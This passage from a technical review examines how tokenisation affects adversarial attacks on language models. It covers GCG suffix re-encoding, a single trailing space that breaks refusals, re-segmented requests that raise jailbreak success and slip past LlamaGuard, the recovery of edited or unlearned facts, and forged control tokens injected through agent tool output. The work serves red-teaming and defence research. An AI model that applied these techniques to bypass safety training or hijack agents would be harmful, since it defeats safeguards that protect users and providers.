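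Sampling adds much more noise, because the model then picks each token at random according to its probabilities. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often models of 7 to 12 billion parameters switched between refusing and complying when only the random seed changed. The average flip rate was 7.8% at temperature 0, where the seed shouldn't matter, and 19.4% at temperature 1, a common setting for chatbots.

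When outputs are sampled, the identity holds for the probabilities of success but not for the outcomes of any single run. Suppose each of the 70 unchanged inputs had an 80% chance of success on each try. Two independent runs would give different outcomes for about 22 of them, more than the 20 outcomes that re-encoding changed in the example. A researcher can avoid this noise by counting the difference for unchanged inputs as zero and using the extra samples on the 30 inputs that changed.

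Sampling also creates a selection problem. If a search stops as soon as one reply counts as a success, some of the attacks it finds will have succeeded by luck. When the researcher tries them again, the ASR will drop even if the IDs are the same. The token-level ASR should therefore come from replies generated after the search has finished.

### Templates and stray spaces

Text-level evaluation often involves the extra step of formatting the text with a chat template, which can introduce errors. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library, warns that some tokenisers automatically add a start token to text they encode. If the template has already added one, the model receives two. A token-level run that reuses the IDs from the search wouldn't have the duplicate, so every text-level input would differ from its token-level counterpart. The guide recommends applying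 the template and encoding in a single step, or turning off the automatic addition.

A user in a Hugging Face thread found the start token, ID 128000, twice at the start of an input. A reply said that the duplicate didn't seem to affect the model's quality much, but that is weak evidence that an attack tuned to one exact sequence would be unaffected.

A template can also wrongly leave out the tokens that open the assistant's turn. Hugging Face notes that the model may then continue the user's message instead of answering it. In experiments by Beyer and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B, switching from Meta's recommended template to the library's default raised GCG's ASR from 77% to 85%, and removing the system prompt lowered it to 47%. Both changes affected the ASR far more than the choice of filter did.

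A single space can matter even more. Lin, Brown and colleagues (2025) discovered this through a mistake in another experiment, as they report in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*. They added one space to the end of the template, where the assistant's reply begins, and sent 100 harmful requests with no other attack. The share of harmful replies rose from 3% to 100% on Vicuna-7B, from 21% to 58% on Mistral-7B and from 0% to 37% on Qwen2-72B. The space had no effect on Llama 2, and on Llama 3 8B the share rose only from 0% to 3%.

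Lin and colleagues trace the effect to tokenisation. Tokenisers usually merge a space with the word after it, so a separate space token is rare in training text and mostly comes before a number. A model whose reply starts with one may therefore begin a numbered list instead of a refusal. Llama 2 normally starts its replies with a space, which might explain why it was unaffected. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned Vicuna on ordinary answers that began with a space, and the ASR fell to 23%, compared with 99% after the same training without the spaces.

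Replies counted as harmful if they contained no stock refusal phrase, and a manual check agreed with this method on 74 of 80 replies. That error rate is much too small to explain a rise from 3% to 100%. A user of an ordinary chat window can't type a space in that position, but an evaluation script can easily leave one there in one condition and not the other, which would produce a difference in ASR unrelated to the attack.

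Omitting a space can also distort the search. For Llama 2, the target phrase that GCG optimises for must include the opening space. Beyer and colleagues found that GCG reached an ASR of 63% after 250 steps without the space and 91% with it. This 28-point difference is as large as the gain that *AdversariaLLM* attributes to several corrections on the same model, so this one token may account for most of that gain. A constrained-search comparison would be misleading if only one of the two searches omitted the space.

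### Position, judges and repeated attempts

An attack's position in the prompt also affects its success. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) used GCG to optimise adversarial tokens either before or after the request, then tested them in both positions. On Vicuna-7B, tokens optimised as a prefix succeeded on 83% of requests in their original position, and on 99% when success in either position counted. For suffixes optimised on Llama 2 and tested on Vicuna, counting success in either position raised the success rate from 24% to 73%.

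Part of such a rise comes from having a second attempt. Moving an attack also changes the text around it, so it may encode to different token IDs. A researcher measuring the re-encoding gap therefore needs to keep the attack in one place.

The choice of judge can change the ASR by more than the gap in the worked example. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacks on a small Qwen model had an ASR of 93.3% when scored by checking for refusal phrases and 62.6% when judged by GPT-4o.

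Using one judge throughout removes this difference, but the judge might still make more mistakes on one kind of reply. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several judges with 6,642 human labels on replies to attacks and found that the judges were often little better than chance. Another automatic judge had already classified all the replies as successful attacks, so they were probably harder to judge than average. Still, a judge might misjudge the strange replies that a damaged suffix can produce. In the worked example, a person could read both replies for each of the 20 changed outcomes, without knowing which came from text input, to find out how much of the gap is real.

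Best-of-n scoring, which counts a success if any of *n* attempts works, makes judge errors more damaging. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, it has a 92% chance of recording at least one false success in 250 harmless replies. Repeated attempts can also hide a real gap between token-ID and text input. An attack that works 30% of the time as token IDs and 15% as text has a gap of 15 points on a single attempt. With 20 independent attempts, the rates rise to 99.9% and 96%, a gap of only 4 points.

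### Checks that isolate tokenisation

A researcher can separate the effect of tokenisation from most of these problems with a few additions to the experiment:

1. Save the complete token IDs that the model receives in both runs and compare them. A doubled start token, a missing end-of-turn token or a stray space will show up immediately, often in every case.
2. Run the original token IDs twice under the same settings. Any disagreement between the two runs comes from sampling, numerical noise or the judge, and gives a baseline for the other comparisons.
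3. Encode the attack's text inside the full prompt, then feed the resulting IDs directly to the model, using the same code as for the original IDs. The text and the software are now the same for both versions, and only the division into tokens differs.
4. Send the same attack as text through the ordinary chat software. The IDs should match those from step 3, and so should the outcome.

Suppose the original IDs succeed on 80 requests, the re-encoded IDs on 66, and the text sent through the chat software on 64. If decoding is deterministic, re-encoding accounts for 14 of the 16 lost successes and the chat software for the other 2. Control tokens need a further comparison, between a token entered as its reserved ID and the same token typed as text.

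## What re-encoding does to attacks optimised on tokens

An attack can still work after re-encoding changes its token IDs. In published studies, re-encoding lowers attack success rates by between almost nothing and ten percentage points or more. Most of the evidence comes from models that label or rank text instead of writing replies.

### How often the tokens change

Decoding tokens to text and re-encoding them changes few of the tokens in ordinary text. *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025) found that 99.5% of text tokens matched, on average, after this process. *Look It Up* (2026) cites a measurement by Yan and Murawaki on text from Llama 2 7B, in which fewer than 0.3% of the tokens changed but 33.6% of 200-token texts contained at least one change. The re-encoding gap depends on the share of texts with at least one change, because a single changed token gives the model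 a different input.

Optimised suffixes are much less stable under re-encoding. At a rate of 0.3% per token, re-encoding would change at most 6% of 20-token passages, whereas nanoGCG's filter for such changes rejected more than half of the candidates in the data from *AdversariaLLM*. The search picks tokens for their effect on the loss, which does not account for whether the tokeniser would keep adjacent tokens separate.

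### Attacks on text classifiers

Some of the earliest figures come from attacks on classifiers, which assign a text one of a few labels, such as "business" or "sport". Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, attacked classifiers built on GPT-2, XLM and BERT for tasks that included sorting news articles and telling positive reviews from negative ones. Their method gives every vocabulary entry a probability at each position in the text and adjusts these probabilities by gradient descent. It then samples up to 100 versions of the text, stopping when the classifier mislabels one. The attack reduced BERT's accuracy on one set of news articles from 95.1% to 2.5%.

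The researchers optimised the attack on tokens but re-encoded the text before scoring it, which changed about 2% of the tokens. In their example, "jui" and "cy" became "juic" and "y". They report that re-encoded texts still fooled the classifier, but they give no separate score for the original token IDs, so the effect of re-encoding on the score is unknown. Repeated sampling might also have hidden some losses, because if the stopping test used re-encoded text, the method would have replaced any sample that no longer worked after re-encoding.

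A 2% token error rate can affect many texts. If the errors were independent, about 55% of 40-token texts would contain one. If they came in pairs, as in "juicy", the share would be about a third. The rate is still low for an optimised attack, probably because the method starts from a real text and keeps most of it. It also uses a language model to penalise unlikely token sequences. Such models mostly see canonical tokenisations in training, so the penalty should also discourage sequences that the tokeniser wouldn't output.

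*Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that misspells important words by splitting each into at least three tokens and replacing the middle ones. The attack keeps the first and last tokens as long as possible, since long tokens are less likely to merge with new neighbours. Even so, re-encoding the text produced different tokens for 31.2% of words. For example, "bo", "sl" and "on" became "bos" and "lon". The targets were BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and ALBERT, and the tasks were classifying whole texts and labelling individual words, such as names.

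Liu and colleagues say that these changes led to only 3% attack failures. They attribute 35% of all failures to re-encoding and the other 65% to poor optimisation. If the 3% is a share of all attacks, about 8.6% of attacks failed in total, which is consistent with their attack success rates of 86% to 96% for labelling words with BERT. Re-encoding would then have lowered the success rate from about 94% to 91%, not counting any attacks that succeeded only because of it. The researchers consider the effect limited, but they call it their method's major limitation because it makes the result harder to control.

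A three-point loss is small for so many changes. The search altered at least two words in each text. If 31.2% of altered words re-encode differently, independently of one another, more than half of the texts would reach the model with tokens other than those the search chose.

A likely reason for the small loss is that re-encoding does not change the characters. A misspelled "boston" is still misspelled, and the classifier may fail to recognise it however the tokeniser splits it. The search also left a margin for error. For whole texts, it aimed to make the wrong label's score 7 higher than the right one's, which corresponds to odds of about 1,100 to 1 in favour of the wrong label. Re-encoding could therefore weaken such an attack considerably without changing the classifier's answer.

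### Attacks on search engines

Re-encoding weakened attacks more when they targeted retrieval models, which turn queries and passages into vectors and return the passages closest to a query. *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023) introduced an attack that optimises a passage's tokens so that the passage ranks highly. An attacker would plant the passage in the collection as text.

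*GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) retested this attack on nine models, using 50 queries and a collection of 8.8 million passages. An attack succeeded if its passage appeared in the top ten results. The older attack succeeded every time on four of the models, but only 35% of the time on E5 and 27% on GTR-T5. Pasting the query into the passage worked better on E5, with a 59% success rate. The paper attributes the poor results mainly to re-encoding, which produced very different tokens from the optimised ones. In a related experiment, the researchers scored the older attack directly on its token IDs. Their own attack, GASLITE, still did better even though it was scored on text, so re-encoding doesn't explain the whole difference.

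GASLITE discards candidates that fail the round trip. With this check turned off and the rest of the algorithm unchanged, its average success rate over five runs on E5, with queries about Harry Potter, fell from 84.6% to 74.4%. The spread between runs rose from 1.9 to 6.8 points.

This experiment compares a restricted search with the text-level results of a free one. Let $A_{\text{ID}}$ and $A_{\text{text}}$ be the free search's success rates with token IDs and with text, and let $A_{\text{res}}$ be the restricted search's success rate. Subtracting the constrained-search gap from the re-encoding gap gives

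$$(A_{\text{ID}} - A_{\text{text}}) - (A_{\text{ID}} - A_{\text{res}}) = A_{\text{res}} - A_{\text{text}} = 10.2 \text{ points}$$

The researchers didn't need to measure the token-level success rate because it cancels out. The re-encoding gap was at least 10 points, unless the restriction itself helped the search. This estimate is for one topic and one model.

### A search that re-encodes as it goes

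*Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* reports results for a generative model, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. The attack succeeded only if the model output a given harmful string exactly. With 20-token prompts, it succeeded on 79.6% of 574 strings with a spending limit of 10 cents per string, and on 86.0% with a limit of 20 cents.

The researchers noticed no effect from re-encoding each candidate, but they give no figures for a search without it. Their observation mainly concerns the constrained-search gap, because the search could adapt to re-encoding at every step. An attack found by a search that ignored re-encoding might do much worse once it is re-encoded.

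The researchers' starting prompts may also have helped. These were repeated copies of the target string, which is ordinary text and so usually survives a round trip. For 28% of the strings, this prompt worked without any search. When they started with random tokens instead, they succeeded on only 2 of the 20 strings they tried.

They also attacked OpenAI's moderation classifier, and a single 20-token suffix got 99.2% of held-out strings past it. The classifier accepts only text, so there is no token-level result for comparison.

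### Splitting the tokens on purpose

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* tested re-splitting as a defence. The researchers used BPE-dropout, which randomly skips some of the tokeniser's merges, breaking text into more, shorter tokens. They optimised 20-token GCG suffixes on Vicuna 7B and Guanaco 7B, then tested them on both models and on Falcon 7B, which has a different vocabulary. They averaged the results over four runs and scored them by checking for refusal phrases.

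| Model | With suffix, no dropout | With suffix, dropout 0.4 | No suffix, no dropout | No suffix, dropout 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 79% | 52% | 6% | 11% |
| Guanaco 7B | 95% | 52% | 31% | 33% |
| Falcon 7B | 70% | 78% | 78% | 73% |

The researchers also plotted results for dropout rates of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8. They found that 0.4 worked best as a defence on Vicuna and Guanaco, so splitting the text more finely didn't reduce the attack success rate further.

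On Vicuna, the suffix raised the ASR by 73 points with normal tokenisation and by 41 points with dropout. On Guanaco, dropout cut the increase from 64 points to 19. The Falcon results don't show whether an attack can still work after re-splitting, because Falcon already gave harmful replies more often without the suffix than with it.

The experiment compares canonical tokenisation with random splitting, so these losses aren't re-encoding gaps. The 79% on Vicuna is already a text-level result because the tokeniser works normally with no dropout.

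Random splitting is a bigger change than an ordinary round trip, which only alters tokens where the search departed from the canonical tokenisation. Dropout can split any token that needed a merge, including those in the request. At a dropout rate of 0.4, the toy tokeniser skips the merge of b and c in "abcd" 40% of the time and outputs something other than [a, bc, d], such as [ab, cd] or four single letters. If each of a suffix's 20 tokens had a 60% chance of surviving, the whole suffix would stay intact about once in 27,000 tries. Dropout also usually produces a sequence that the tokeniser would never output without it, whereas ordinary re-encoding returns a canonical one.

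The researchers then tried to design an attack to withstand the defence, using a suffix of single characters separated by spaces. Dropout can split little of such a suffix, but the search also has far fewer tokens to choose from. Without dropout, the new attack succeeded on only 7% of requests on Vicuna, about the same as with no attack. On Guanaco, it succeeded on 77% without dropout and 50% with it, perhaps because dropout was still splitting the request into smaller tokens.

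### Why the results differ

The type of model can't fully explain why some attacks lose more effectiveness than others. Attacks on classifiers might lose less than attacks on generative models because they often need only a wrong label, whereas GCG tries to elicit a particular opening phrase. This fits the small losses on classifiers and the large ones on Vicuna and Guanaco. But random splitting caused the large losses, and no one noticed any loss on GPT-3.5, which had to output an exact string. Re-encoding also clearly weakened attacks on retrieval models, which, like classifiers, don't write replies.

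The timing of the check explains more. A search that scores or filters candidates by their re-encoded text can drop those that won't survive, while in a search that ignores re-encoding, the failures appear only at the end. The GASLITE experiment is the best test of this because the researchers changed only the check, and it made a 10-point difference. The GPT-3.5 result also fits, as does GCG with the filter that Geisler and colleagues describe, which removes most of the problem during the search. The classifier attacks fit less well, because re-encoding did little harm even though neither paper describes a round-trip check during the optimisation.

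The remaining difference may come from how much an attack can weaken before it fails. The classifier attacks changed or misspelled real words and aimed for a comfortable margin. In the retrieval experiment, turning off the check lowered the average similarity between the passage and its target only from 0.975 to 0.971. That was enough for the attack to lose 10 points, because the passage had to rank in the top ten among millions of others.

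GCG suffixes probably tolerate changes to their tokens less well than the classifier attacks do. Many are gibberish, with little ordinary meaning that could survive such a change, and a search that stops at its first success may find a suffix that only just works. Still, some of the suffixes that Zou and colleagues found also worked on commercial models with different tokenisers, so part of their effect must come from the text itself.

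### The missing measurement for generative models

Few published studies, even from 2025 and 2026, compare token-level and text-level ASR for the same finished suffixes on generative models. *AdversariaLLM* reports an ASR gain, but it comes from comparing two different searches. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) comes closer by reporting paired ASRs for the same text under different token IDs, but it studies control tokens in forged tool output. *Adversarial Tokenization* shows that segmentation alone can change whether a generative model complies with a request, so there is no reason to assume that a suffix will behave the same after re-encoding changes its token IDs.

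The re-encoding gap is probably small for attacks from a filtered search. If finished attacks failed the whole-conversation check as often as the candidates that nanoGCG's filter accepted did, the gap would be at most about 4 points. Finished attacks might fail more often, because the search selects for low loss regardless of the boundaries.

For an unfiltered search, the same reasoning gives only a very loose limit, because bad pairs of tokens can build up over hundreds of steps. Most finished suffixes could therefore change when re-encoded, which could lower the ASR by almost nothing or by nearly all of it. No standard correction can convert a token-level result, such as *Claudini*'s 100%, to a text-level one.

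The dropout results suggest that many suffixes would still work after re-encoding, since the one on Vicuna added 41 points even under dropout, which is much harsher. But those suffixes already worked as text, so they may be more robust than the ones an unfiltered search would find. Measuring the gap between token-ID and text input directly would take little compute compared with the search, because a standard GCG run tests 256,000 candidates for a single request, while scoring the finished attack both ways takes two replies.

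## Same text, different segmentation: attacks that need token-ID input

An attack can leave a text unchanged and alter only its segmentation, meaning where one token ends and the next begins. Such an attack loses its whole effect when the text is re-encoded, though a GCG suffix may still work.

### Counting the segmentations of a word

A string of $n$ characters has $n-1$ gaps between neighbouring characters, and each gap either is a token boundary or isn't. If the vocabulary contains every substring, the string has $2^{n-1}$ segmentations. In a diagram in *Adversarial Tokenization*, all ten substrings of the four-character string "␣cat" (where ␣ is a space) are tokens, so the string has $2^3 = 8$ segmentations: [␣cat], [␣, cat], [␣c, at], [␣ca, t], [␣, c, at], [␣, ca, t], [␣c, a, t] and [␣, c, a, t]. Common tokenisers output the first.

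Real vocabularies lack many substrings, which lowers the count. The toy vocabulary has no entry for abc, bcd or abcd, so "abcd" has five segmentations instead of eight. To count them without writing them out, let $N(i)$ be the number of ways to segment the first $i$ characters of a string $x$, and add up the possibilities for the last token:

$$N(i) = \sum_{\substack{j<i \\ x_{j+1}\cdots x_i \in V}} N(j), \qquad N(0) = 1$$

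Here $V$ is the vocabulary. For "abcd", the values from $N(0)$ to $N(4)$ are 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5.

The number of segmentations still grows exponentially with the length of the text. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports 52 segmentations of the word "Tokens" with Llama 2's vocabulary, and more than $10^{267}$ of the paper's own abstract. Six letters can be split in at most 32 ways, so the 52 presumably include the space that Llama 2's tokeniser adds before the word. Llama 2 gave the canonical tokenisation of "Tokens" nearly all of the probability, as expected of a model trained on canonical text.

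A text interface reduces all of these segmentations to one, so all eight versions of "␣cat" become [␣cat]. If an attack only re-segments a request, its text-level ASR is the ASR of the plain request. The re-encoding gap is then the attack's whole effect, and the usual no-attack baseline already gives the text-level ASR.

### Do models still understand the text?

Re-segmenting a request is useful to an attacker only if the model can still understand it. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, gave three instruction-tuned models randomly segmented questions from 20 benchmarks. Qwen 2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its usual performance, Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7% and OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1%. Splitting the questions into single characters lowered these figures to 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%.

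An unusual segmentation can even improve a model's accuracy. When Zheng and colleagues grouped digits from the right instead of the left, so that the groups lined up with thousands and millions, Llama 3.1's accuracy on ten-digit addition and subtraction rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

The models seem to treat oddly segmented words as misspelled. Llama 3.1 8B repeated an oddly segmented word correctly 92% of the time. But when it had to pick the misspelled word from a pair in which the other word was only oddly segmented, it was right 55.8% of the time, not much better than guessing.

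Most of this evidence comes from English, and models do worse in other languages. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) tested 27 languages and found that random segmentation lowered scores by an average of 23.7% on Llama 3.1 8B, 11.4% on Qwen3 8B and 9.9% on Gemma 3 12B. The drops were larger in languages that the tokeniser already breaks into many pieces.

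### What happens to refusals

*Adversarial Tokenization* tested whether changing the segmentation affects refusals as little as it affects understanding. The harmful requests came from three public datasets: AdvBench (520 requests), Malicious (100) and MasterKey (45). For each request, the researchers searched for a segmentation that made the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing, which is the same kind of objective as GCG's. The models were small versions of Llama 3 (1 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2 billion) and OLMo 2 (7 billion).

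They compared the results with GCG and with two attacks that work in ordinary text. AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm to evolve wording that surrounds the request, and FFA puts the request in a fixed, deceptive template. The researchers sampled 32 replies per attack and counted a success when GPT-4o mini gave a reply the highest of five harmfulness scores. The table shows the ASRs in per cent. The "difference" column shows the re-encoding gap of the re-segmented requests in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

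| Model and dataset | Plain request | Re-segmented | Difference | GCG | AutoDAN | FFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, AdvBench | 1.1 | 23.7 | 22.6 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3, Malicious | 5.1 | 39.4 | 34.3 | 25.7 | 9.9 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3, MasterKey | 9.7 | 27.2 | 17.5 | 12.8 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Gemma 2, AdvBench | 0.6 | 6.1 | 5.6 | 20.1 | 49.3 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 2, Malicious | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 27.2 | 33.4 | 3.4 |
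| Gemma 2, MasterKey | 7.4 | 11.5 | 4.1 | 15.4 | 17.1 | 8.4 |
| OLMo 2, AdvBench | 0.3 | 10.8 | 10.5 | 1.3 | 18.5 | 24.3 |
| OLMo 2, Malicious | 0.9 | 9.0 | 8.1 | 2.2 | 19.3 | 35.7 |
| OLMo 2, MasterKey | 8.5 | 13.4 | 4.9 | 6.7 | 18.5 | 24.7 |

On Llama 3, re-segmenting the request beat the other three attacks on every dataset. On Gemma 2 it did much worse than GCG and AutoDAN, and on OLMo 2 it beat only GCG. Both GCG and re-segmentation might have done better with longer searches. The researchers ran GCG for 100 steps, compared with the 500 used by Zou and colleagues, and cut the re-segmentation search short to save computing time.

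The researchers also inserted the re-segmented requests into the other attacks. On OLMo 2, this raised AutoDAN's ASR from 18.5% to 55.1% on AdvBench and from 19.3% to 63.8% on Malicious. Re-encoding would turn the combined attack back into plain AutoDAN, so its ASR would return to 18.5% and 19.3%. On Gemma 2, however, the combination lowered AutoDAN's ASR on AdvBench from 49.3% to 43.5%.

### How the paper treats access to token IDs

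*Adversarial Tokenization* acknowledges that closed models that don't accept raw token sequences "inherently prevent" the attack. The search also needs the model's output probabilities, which many providers restrict. The results therefore apply mainly to someone running an open-weight model, whose parameters can be downloaded.

Two further experiments in the paper rely on stronger assumptions about access. In one, the researchers gave the re-segmented requests to safety classifiers, which are models that screen prompts for harmful content. LlamaGuard wrongly classified 3.3% of the plain AdvBench requests as safe, and 16.2% of the re-segmented ones. This result assumes that the classifier receives the attacker's token IDs. If the software decodes the prompt and passes it to the classifier as text, LlamaGuard receives the plain request.

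LlamaGuard flagged 2% of harmless questions as unsafe when they were plain and 3% when they were re-segmented, but 57% when they carried a GCG suffix and 95% when they were in an FFA template. Re-segmentation may have got past LlamaGuard because the model had learned to recognise the wording of known attacks, which re-segmented requests lack.

The other experiment tests prompt injection, in which an attacker adds instructions to a user's message. The added instructions worked more often when the researchers re-segmented them. In the experiment, the user's request has the canonical segmentation and the attacker's tokens follow it directly. Someone who plants text in a web page or document couldn't choose the segmentation, because the tokeniser would process that text too. The attacker would need access to the input between the tokeniser and the model.

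The obvious defence is to decode and re-encode every input. The researchers say that this solves the problem completely only if each string has a single ID, and that real vocabularies don't meet this condition. In Gemma 2, for example, IDs 330 and 235317 both decode to "q". The researchers count 8,381 such pairs in Gemma 2 and 309,862 in Llama 3. These duplicates don't help the attacker, because the tokeniser encodes "q" the same way whichever ID the attacker chose. Re-encoding removes the attacker's choice of segmentation, though it can also lose information that a legitimate user wanted to keep, such as an incomplete byte sequence.

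### Training on varied segmentations

If refusals depend on the canonical tokenisation because models rarely see any other, training on several segmentations of each text might help. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, tried this on multiple-choice questions instead of refusals. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on puzzles about the letters inside words, such as counting them. They measured its accuracy on questions with canonical segmentations, random segmentations, and adversarial segmentations, which they found by searching for ones that pushed the model towards a wrong answer.

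| Segmentations used in fine-tuning | Canonical | Random | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical only | 94.0% | 64.2% | 6.1% |
| Varied | 93.8–96.2% | 89.0–97.6% | 69.6% |

The ranges cover three training runs that split the text to different degrees. Training on varied segmentations did not lower accuracy on questions with canonical segmentation, and it does not make the model more expensive to run. It removed most of the weakness, but a well-chosen segmentation still lowered accuracy by about 25 points.

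The model trained only on canonical text had 64.2% accuracy under random segmentation and 6.1% under the adversarial search. Averages over random segmentations, like those in *Broken Tokens?*, are therefore a poor guide to what an attacker can achieve by choosing the segmentation.

Puzzles about letters probably exaggerate the effect. Steger and colleagues also tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without fine-tuning it. Random segmentation lowered its scores by 13.6 points on the puzzles but by only 2 to 7 points on six ordinary benchmarks. Putting ten solved examples with varied segmentations in the prompt recovered most of the loss on the puzzles.

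Ghosh and Jyothi found that fine-tuning on several segmentations of English text made models more robust in other languages. Neither study measured refusals, so it is still a guess that the same training would make safety behaviour less dependent on segmentation.

### Edited and deleted knowledge

Developers sometimes replace a fact stored in a trained model (knowledge editing) or remove one (unlearning), often by adjusting a small part of the model's weights. In *The Tokens Remember*, Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) tested whether such changes hold when the same question is segmented differently. They applied six techniques to five open-weight models with 8 to 13 billion parameters, using facts from six datasets, and asked about each fact with 30 random segmentations of the same prompt.

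On average, 38.6% of the re-segmented prompts brought back the old answer. The rate varied from 19.7% to 58.9% depending on the model, technique and dataset. Some of these cases may involve edits that had also failed with canonical tokenisation, because the researchers describe excluding failed edits only in a later experiment.

The edits look less effective when compared with the models' performance before editing. Llama 3 gave the original answer to 70.1% of re-segmented prompts on facts about authors before an edit with a technique called MEMIT, and to 43.8% afterwards. The edit therefore removed only about three-eighths of the correct answers.

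In the later experiment, Baser and colleagues tried to recover the old answer without access to the original model. Their first guess was right for 60.9% of facts, and the right answer was among their top five guesses for 74.5%. They state at the outset that they assume the attacker can run the model locally, submit any token IDs and read its internal activations. A hosted version would give typed prompts only the canonical tokenisation, so someone typing the same prompts there would get the edited answer if the edit had worked.

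Repeating a MEMIT edit on the segmentations that bypassed it reduced the bypass rate from 32% to 4% after four rounds. But the side effects on neighbouring facts grew to 8.6 times their original size, which a developer who wants to change one fact may not accept.

### Does this matter for hosted models?

A company that offers its model only through a text interface could reasonably say that none of these attacks affect its service. Every figure in the "re-segmented" column above would drop to the figure for the plain request, so the 39.4% on Llama 3 would not apply.

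The results are still evidence about how models learn to refuse. Re-segmenting the same wording raised Llama 3's ASR by 17 to 34 points, so this model's refusals must depend partly on particular tokens. *Adversarial Tokenization* proposes that pre-training uses enough text for a word's meaning to spread to many segmentations, but safety training uses too little. The knowledge-editing results fit this account, since an edit is also a small, late change. But neither study varied the amount of training. The gaps of only 1 to 6 points on Gemma 2 also suggest that the dependence is much weaker in some models, or that the search was worse at finding it.

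It is harder to say what this means for typed attacks. In *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, Li, Wu and Liu (2026) argue that typed changes to a text can weaken refusals by altering its segmentation. They found no deliberately fragmented prompts in 30,000 examples from three public alignment datasets. But a typed change also alters the characters, and the tokeniser then gives the new text its own canonical tokenisation. The effects of re-segmentation and misspelling may overlap somewhat, since Llama 3.1 barely distinguishes odd segmentation from bad spelling, but the ASR of a re-segmented request is not an estimate of the ASR of a misspelled one.

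Hosted models can also process non-canonical segmentations when no customer submits token IDs. Geh and colleagues found that models sometimes generate them, mostly in code and in languages other than English. Those tokens then become part of the model's input as it continues generating. Ghosh and Jyothi point out that pruning or replacing a tokeniser after training changes how the same text is segmented. Providers that randomly re-split prompts as a defence change the segmentation deliberately. Providers would benefit from testing refusals on re-segmented requests before making such changes, even if their customers can only send text.

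## Control tokens: reserved IDs against the same characters typed as text

Splitting an ordinary word into unusual tokens changes how the model processes that word. Splitting a control token can also remove one of the template's markers for where a turn begins or ends.

Suppose token 8 in the toy vocabulary, which closes the user's turn, prints as "dad", and someone types "bdadb". If the tokeniser recognises "dad" as the marker, the model receives [7, 1, 8, 1, 8], in which the user's turn seems to end after the first b. If the tokeniser treats the message as plain text, the model receives [7, 1, 3, 0, 3, 1, 8], which decodes to the same characters but ends the turn only after the second b, as it should.

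Tokenisers often keep reserved strings in a separate table and look for them before tokenising the rest of the text. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, gives an example from Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model whose marker for the assistant's turn can become either the single ID 32001 or six ordinary tokens. The title comes from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's comparison with SQL injection, in which a website treats a visitor's text as part of a database command.

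### Which settings decide

Programs differ in whether they convert a special token typed as text into its reserved ID by default. According to Hugging Face's *Tokenizer* documentation, the library keeps special tokens whole unless the user turns on `split_special_tokens`, an option that dates from August 2023. The server in llama.cpp, a program for running models locally, also recognises special tokens by default when tokenising text, and *server : add parse_special option to /tokenize endpoint (#14783)* lets the user turn this off. OpenAI's tiktoken library raises an error by default if a text contains a special token, but PyTorch's fine-tuning library overrides that setting and encodes the token as regular text.

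Mistral's *Control Tokens*, a guide to the company's tokenisers, describes a stricter design in which control tokens exist only as IDs. The software inserts them around the encoded message, so no typed string can produce one. But this protection applies only when that software encodes the text. In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) tested a Mistral model with the tokeniser published alongside it, and that tokeniser did convert typed markers into reserved IDs.

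They also audited 256 popular chat tokenisers, all of which converted at least one typed marker by default. With Hugging Face's option turned on, 56.6% still did. The option covers only tokens that developers have flagged as special, and many don't flag the markers for tool calls and tool results. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* found the same problem in 33 of 67 distinct tokeniser configurations, which cover 255 of the 400 chat models it examined.

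An attack that contains a reserved ID is therefore reachable on some servers but not others. A round-trip check can show which case applies only if it uses the target server's settings. If the researcher's tokeniser recognises "dad" as a marker, [8] decodes and re-encodes to [8] and passes. But a server that treats typed markers as plain text would encode the same text as [3, 0, 3].

### The matched-token design

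*Same Bytes, Different Authority* measures how much difference the reserved ID makes when the text stays the same. It studies prompt injection in agents, which are models that call tools such as an email or banking service. The attacker controls only the text that one tool returns. That text contains an instruction and imitation turn markers that make the instruction seem to come from a more trusted source.

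The simplest comparison would give the model the markers once as reserved IDs and once as ordinary tokens. But spelling out the markers also makes the input 7 to 33 tokens longer, and the extra tokens might affect the model by themselves. The researchers therefore added a condition called Matched, which keeps the reserved IDs and splits ordinary words elsewhere in the tool's output until the token count is the same. In the toy vocabulary, a tool result that reads "abcdbcdad" could take these forms:

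| Condition | Form of the marker | Toy input | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved | Reserved ID | [0, 4, 3, 4, 8] | 5 |
| Split | Ordinary tokens | [0, 4, 3, 4, 3, 0, 3] | 7 |
| Matched | Reserved ID, with other text split further | [0, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 8] | 7 |

A fourth condition, Plaintext, uses the same instruction but replaces the markers with role labels in plain words. It shows how well the injection works without imitating the template.

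The paper defines the identity gap as

$$\Delta = \mathrm{ASR}(\text{Matched}) - \mathrm{ASR}(\text{Split})$$

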